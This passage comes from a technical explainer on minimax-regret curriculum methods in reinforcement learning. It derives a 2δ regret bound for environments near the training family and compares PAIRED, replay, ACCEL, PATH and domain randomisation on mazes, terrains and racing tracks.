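- **New feature:** loose gravel, which no friction value reproduces.

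If the robot's maximum regret over the family is 10, its regret on the floor with a friction of 0.3 is at most 10, however rare that floor was. This bound does not apply to a friction of 0.2 or to gravel, which are outside the family. Whether a change counts as an out-of-range value or a new feature depends on how the designer describes the family. A 21-by-21 maze is a new feature for a generator with a fixed 13-by-13 grid, but an out-of-range value if grid size is a parameter.

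### A bound for environments close to the family

Some guarantee survives if the new environment is close enough to a member of the family. Suppose that every policy's return in a new environment $\eta$ is within $\delta$ of its return in some member $\theta$. Then

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\eta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_\eta(\pi') - U_\eta(\pi) \;\le\; \left(\max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') + \delta\right) - \left(U_\theta(\pi) - \delta\right) = \mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi) + 2\delta.$$

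The best achievable return can be up to $\delta$ higher in the new environment $\eta$ than in $\theta$, and the policy's own return can be up to $\delta$ lower. Regret in $\theta$ is at most the maximum regret over the family, so regret in $\eta$ is at most that maximum plus $2\delta$.

Suppose that each of the four policies in the table earns a return on a new floor that is within 5 of its return in θ2. Policy C has a regret of 20 in θ2, so its regret on the new floor is at most 30, which it reaches if D earns 85 and C earns 55. A designer who knows only that returns on the new floor are within 5 of those in some member of the family can use C's maximum regret of 25, which gives a limit of 35.

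The guarantee on worst-case return loses $\delta$ only once, because it involves no comparison with another policy. Policy B earns at least 10 in every member of the family, so it earns at least 5 on the new floor. A high average gives no such guarantee for a single environment. Policy A averages 83 but could earn as little as 15 on the new floor.

A designer can sometimes calculate $\delta$ from transition probabilities. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, episodes last 100 steps, and the two environments have the same rewards and observations. Suppose also that their next-state probabilities differ by a total variation distance of at most 0.001 in every state. One can then imagine running both environments side by side, with matching outcomes until the first step where they differ. The chance of a first difference is at most 0.001 at each step, so the chance of any difference in 100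 steps is at most

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095.$$

Returns can differ only if the episodes differ, so $\delta$ is at most 0.095. A policy with a maximum regret of 0.10 over the family therefore has a regret of at most 0.29 in the new environment. If the transition probabilities differ by up to 0.01 instead, $\delta$ could be as large as 0.63, and the bound on regret would then be useless because it exceeds 1.

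Designers rarely know $\delta$. Someone who could measure a real floor's transition probabilities to within 0.001 in every state could add that floor to the simulator. The condition also covers every policy, including ones that nobody would use. If a new wall blocks a corridor, a policy that follows a fixed list of moves goes from success to failure, so $\delta$ is close to 1, even though an agent that observes its surroundings might walk around the wall. The proof requires the condition for only two policies, the trained one and the best one in the new environment, but the designer doesn't know the best one.

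Changes in appearance cause a similar problem. Painting the floor red doesn't affect the physics, but a policy that stops whenever it sees red would lose its whole return. If red never appeared in training, neither the training data nor the objective determines how the network reacts to it. The bound therefore can't guarantee how a robot will perform in a world that looks new. A large $\delta$ doesn't mean that the robot will fail either, since the bound is only an upper limit.

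### Rare members and large families

Dennis and colleagues tested agents on six maze layouts and described two of them as out-of-distribution because of their number of blocks. One of these, with 50 blocks, is within the family that PAIRED's adversary can build. The adversary has 50 steps in which to place blocks on a 13-by-13 grid, and a step has no effect if the chosen cell is already occupied, so it can build anything from an empty room to a maze with 50 blocks. The 50-block maze is a rare member of this family, since 50 blocks placed at random under this rule fill only about 43 cells on average.

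All the methods did well on both tests, although worst-case training did significantly worse than the others with 50 blocks. A third layout, Four Rooms, also had as many walls as a normal training layout, but arranged in a way that random placement seldom produces. An agent can usually cross it in almost a straight line, so it does little to separate good navigators from poor ones.

A more recent comparison is by Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PATH, requires the designer to say which changes make an environment harder. In mazes, it starts from an empty room and adds between one and five blocks whenever the agent's average return in the current maze is high enough. If the agent fails to reach that level after a set number of attempts, PATH abandons the maze and starts again from another empty room. It follows many such sequences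 in parallel. After 20,000 policy updates, Liu and Chen tested each method on 1,000 random mazes and 1,000 random terrains for a two-legged walker, all drawn from the training family:

| Training method | Mazes solved | Terrains solved | Average return on terrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 95.0% | 1% | 9.9 |
| Replay | 97.7% | 2% | 15.4 |
| ACCEL | 97.6% | 4% | 18.1 |
| PATH | 99.4% | 11% | 43.0 |

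In mazes, domain randomisation was within five percentage points of the best method. Many random mazes are easy, so this result is weak evidence about performance on rare ones. The terrains were much harder, and PATH solved almost three times as many as ACCEL. On five further classes of terrain, including stairs, pits and stumps, with 128 examples each, PATH averaged about 0.9 and ACCEL less than 0.6, where 0 is a return of −100 and 1 is a return of 300. The family's parameters already describe these kinds of obstacles, so none of them is a new feature.

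PATH can switch to choosing environments by positive value loss, one of the usual regret estimates, but it never reached that stage in the maze experiments. Its advantage there came entirely from practising on easy environments before hard ones. In the walking experiments, this ordering helped most early on, and the regret estimate helped later. PATH switched after about 8,000 updates, and when Liu and Chen prevented the switch, progress on terrain with pits levelled off. A version that used the regret estimate from the start learned more slowly at first but eventually overtook the version that never used it.

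In the tests of ATLAS by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, domain randomisation caught up with replay and ACCEL once most of the training problems were solvable. In the main experiment, the generator drew tasks and layouts independently, only 2.7% of the resulting problems were solvable, and domain randomisation failed. A second generator drew the layout first and then wrote a task using only the objects in it. This raised the solvable share to 83.4%, giving the agent about 31 times as many problems it could learn from. Domain randomisation then solved about 91.6% of a hand-designed test set, as many as replay and ACCEL, and matched them on the hardest problems in a large random sample. Replay and ACCEL improved by only 1 to 3% with the change of generator.

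Most of the original gap therefore came from the supply of solvable problems. Selecting by regret and writing a better generator can both improve that supply, so a designer who can write a better generator may gain little from selecting by regret. In many domains, however, checking whether a problem is solvable is as hard as solving it. Even the improved generator can produce a task that requires a key the agent cannot reach.

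The 150 hand-designed problems include some inside and some outside the training distribution. In one, the agent has to stand in front of a square, but unlocking the door to the nearest square makes the task impossible. In another, the agent has to patrol several rooms and isn't told that it will need keys. These problems test planning and exploration better than a random sample does, but the overall score combines problems from inside and outside the distribution, so it can't show how much performance drops outside the family.

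Very large families make it harder to say what counts as familiar. Procgen's games generate so many levels that an agent trained on some of them nearly always meets a new level at test time. Jiang reports Procgen experiments with the original 2021 version of prioritised replay, which selects levels with large value-prediction errors. It significantly reduced the gap between training and test returns in 7 of the 16 games. An alternative that selected levels according to the agent's returns significantly reduced the gap in only 2 games and widened it in others, so selection alone doesn't improve generalisation. However, these results provide little evidence about regret outside the family, because the test levels came from the same generators as the training levels and prediction error isn't regret.

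Mitsides and colleagues trained agents for the survival game Craftax on environments written by a language model. The agents sometimes won late-game fights in which agents from every earlier method had a success rate of 0. This is good evidence that unusual practice environments can teach skills the ordinary game rarely exercises, but one fifth of the training took place in Craftax itself, so the agents were already familiar with the world in which they were tested.

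### Mazes and race tracks beyond the training range

PAIRED's best-known results come from two difficult layouts, Labyrinth and Maze. Its agents succeeded in 40% of trials in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze, compared with 10% and 0% for agents from worst-case training and 0% in both for agents from domain randomisation. PAIRED also had a large advantage in a layout with 16 rooms. Dennis and colleagues tried two other ways of estimating regret, one using a population of agents and the other treating whichever of two agents was ahead as the antagonist. Both did better than worst-case training and domain randomisation on the difficult layouts, but worse than the original PAIRED.

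Labyrinth and Maze may lie outside the training family, but Dennis and colleagues do not give their wall counts. A standard maze without loops on a 13-by-13 grid has 49 open cells in a regular pattern and 48 more that connect them, which leaves 72 walls. An adversary limited to 50 walls can't build it. If Maze has this structure, it is outside the family, and the minimax regret guarantee would not apply to it even if training had been perfect. A labyrinth with wider or fewer corridors could still be inside the family.

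Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with more runs and more mazes. They trained ten agents with each method for 250 million steps and tested them on Labyrinth, Maze, a variant of each, and the 16 rooms. They also tested them on mazes without loops and on long corridors, both generated afresh for every attempt. Robust replay had a significantly higher overall success rate than domain randomisation after the same number of policy updates. Well before 250 million steps, it had also surpassed PAIRED's results after 3 billion steps.

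The replay agent had learned roughly the right-hand rule, which is to follow the wall on one's right. This helps explain how it could solve mazes that its generator was unlikely or unable to build. In a maze without loops, all the walls connect to the outer boundary, so following them eventually leads through every corridor, whatever the size of the maze. In an open room with scattered blocks, the agent can end up circling one block forever. Training on random mazes with few walls therefore does little to encourage the rule, while selection for high regret favours mazes where it is useful.

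The agent also sees only a 5-by-5 area, so a maze with a new overall layout can still consist of familiar pieces. Dennis and colleagues make this point about PAIRED, whose mazes often looked like parts of a real maze from the agent's position. A rule based on nearby walls can transfer much further than the $2\delta$ bound suggests. But the transfer then depends on which rule the network learns, and minimax regret doesn't guarantee a general one.

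Liu and Chen also tested their agents on ten hand-designed mazes. The training family allowed up to 60 blocks, so a standard loop-free maze with 72 walls would fall outside it here too. PATH succeeded in 98% of attempts, while replay and ACCEL succeeded in about 80%, although all three had solved more than 97% of random mazes. A near-perfect score inside the family is therefore a poor predictor of performance on difficult layouts. PATH's result is further evidence that an agent can do very well on such layouts without regret-based training, since PATH never used its regret estimate in mazes.

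ACCEL's score also depends on the choice of average. Its mean over the ten mazes was about 80%, but its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, was close to 100%. An agent that always solved eight mazes and never solved the other two would have a mean of 80% and an interquartile mean of 100%. The interquartile mean reduces the effect of an occasional bad run on comparisons, but it discards the lowest quarter of results, the part that worst-case and CVaR objectives are meant to improve. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also use the interquartile mean for their hand-designed tests, though they report the tail separately for problems inside the family.

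Jiang and colleagues tested agents on race tracks that are clearly outside the training family. Their generator draws a closed track through at most 12 control points, while the 20 test tracks were copied from real Formula 1 circuits, which 12 points cannot describe. After 5 million steps of training, robust replay did significantly better than domain randomisation. It also beat the best earlier agent for this simulator, which had trained for more than 400 times as many steps. Robust replay's lowest return over ten attempts at each track was also higher on average, so the improvement wasn't limited to easy tracks.

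Domain randomisation did moderately well on these circuits, although it failed in the difficult mazes. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the driver earning reward throughout the lap rather than only at the end, and to random tracks sometimes including the hairpin bends that make real circuits difficult. PAIRED and its version with replay did worse than domain randomisation, so aiming for high regret was not enough when the method estimated regret badly. In the experiments with hidden black ice described earlier, ordinary replay also did worse than domain randomisation on Formula 1 tracks, so the ranking changed with road conditions even though the test tracks were of the same kind.

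The choice of regret estimate also affects results on hand-designed mazes. Mead and colleagues found that replay and ACCEL both did better on these mazes with the estimate they introduced than with positive value loss or MaxMC. A weak result for a regret-based method may therefore be partly due to its estimate.

None of the recent comparisons by Mead, Liu and Furelos-Blanco and their colleagues included agents trained for worst-case return or CVaR. For difficult mazes, the evidence against worst-case training comes from the 2020 and 2021 experiments, whose adversaries could build unsolvable mazes, so it doesn't show how worst-case training would generalise if the designer removed those mazes first. Training for CVaR on the solvable mazes would be worth adding to the same tests, because it emphasises difficult layouts without needing an estimate of regret.

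### New features and physical robots

Widening the training family to cover features it lacks can make learning harder. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues extended their training tasks from simple sequences to tasks with several possible routes to completion. The wider family still included every simple sequence, yet replay's success rate on the hand-designed problems fell by about 35%, though it remained well above that of domain randomisation. The agent had more to learn in the same training time, and many of the new problems may have been of little use for the test.

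A family can sometimes reproduce some effects of a feature it doesn't contain. In the hopping-robot experiment, training varied the torque on the joints, while the test varied mass and friction. Extra torque against the robot's movement has some of the same effects as a heavier body, which may be why practice against PAIRED's adversary transferred. The $2\delta$ bound reflects this, since $\delta$ is smaller when a setting in the family matches the missing feature's effects more closely.

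Physical robots differ from their simulators in many ways at once. A motor may respond late, a joint may bend slightly, and a camera may lose contrast in bright light. If the simulator has no parameter for motor delay, no choice of objective will make the agent train on delayed motors. The designer can add one or randomise other parameters, such as motor strength, in the hope that a policy that copes with weak motors will also cope with delayed ones.

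Most successes on real machines come from domain randomisation and its adaptive versions. Jiang and colleagues credit the adaptive versions with helping to transfer policies from simulators to robots. Dennis and colleagues accept that domain randomisation has worked in practice, but note that it requires careful parameter choices. These successes show that training for average performance over a well-chosen family can produce a policy good enough for a real robot. Whether it works better than training to minimise regret remains unclear from these results, because the designers usually had no regret-trained policy for comparison.

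The experiments with PAIRED, replay, ACCEL and PATH described here were all in simulation, and Liu and Chen name transfer to real robots as a next step. Regret-based selection could help if the simulator's difficult cases resemble those the real robot faces. It could also do harm by concentrating training on cases that are difficult only because the simulator is inaccurate. For example, if simulated feet sink into the floor at certain friction values, a policy adapted to this error may earn far more than the current one. Regret is then high, and the agent trains on a problem that doesn't occur on real floors. Domain randomisation would also include those friction values, but only at the rate the designer set.

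Mead and colleagues suggest using a learned world model to extend DEGen to robots, but that would not avoid this problem. An agent trained in the model would also learn from the model's errors, so the designer would still have to test the agent on a real robot.

### Other explanations for the differences

Methods differ in more than their objectives. Using the same objective, Dennis and colleagues found that agents learned to solve paths of about 15 steps on average when the adversary chose a position for each object, but only about 2 steps when it filled the grid cell by cell. They suggest that an untrained cell-by-cell adversary builds mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent learns anything and the regret estimate stays at zero. Since this one design choice made a sevenfold difference, it is risky to attribute a smaller difference between two methods to regret alone.

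The choice of settings can also favour one method. Dennis and colleagues chose settings for the transfer tests by measuring success on a different maze, a different labyrinth, a layout with nine rooms, and mazes with 5 and 40 blocks. The final layouts were new, but the settings had been chosen for working on similar ones, so success in Labyrinth is weaker evidence about unforeseen environments than it appears. The researchers searched the shared settings equally for every method, but PAIRED had additional options, such as whether the agents should train on regret. Domain randomisation has no adversary, so it had fewer settings to tune.

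Computing time is difficult to equalise across methods. Jiang and colleagues compared replay with domain randomisation after the same number of policy updates, but replay also runs extra episodes only to score new mazes. Liu and Chen also compared methods by policy updates, although PATH's updates took almost twice as long once it started using the regret estimate. Comparing methods after equal updates is a reasonable way to study which environments are most useful for training. A designer with limited computing time would rather know which method is best after the same number of hours, since domain randomisation could use the time saved on scoring for extra training.

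The number of independent training runs is often small. PAIRED's 18% success rate in Maze is nine successes in 50 trials, ten from each of five runs. Trials from the same run are not independent, because they use the same trained network. Suppose that two of the five runs produced all nine successes. If PAIRED and domain randomisation were equally good, and any two of their ten runs were equally likely to be the successful ones, both would come from PAIRED 22% of the time. PAIRED's 40% in Labyrinth and its lead in the 16 rooms make luck a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. The ten runs per method in the later replay experiments are more convincing than another hundred trials with the same five networks would be.

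Researchers have also used the same mazes for years. Mead and colleagues took their eight standard test mazes from earlier papers and rearranged them for experiments in which the agent needed a key to unlock a door. When many groups develop methods using the same test mazes, they tend to keep the ideas that work there, even if nobody trains on those mazes. The layouts are also similar enough that an agent that has learned to follow walls is likely to succeed in several of them, so results on ten mazes may be much weaker evidence than ten independent tests.

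Jiang and colleagues generated a new layout for each attempt in two of their tests, so those results don't depend on particular mazes. Rutherford and colleagues introduced a procedure that tests an agent on the environments in a random sample where it does worst. This also avoids relying on particular mazes, but it only covers environments inside the family. To test out-of-range values, a designer could train every agent on friction from 0.3 to 1.0, test it at 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and so on, and compare its return with the best achievable at each value. This would show where agents trained on each objective start to fail and how quickly their performance falls, whereas a single hand-designed maze gives only one point at an unknown distance from the family.
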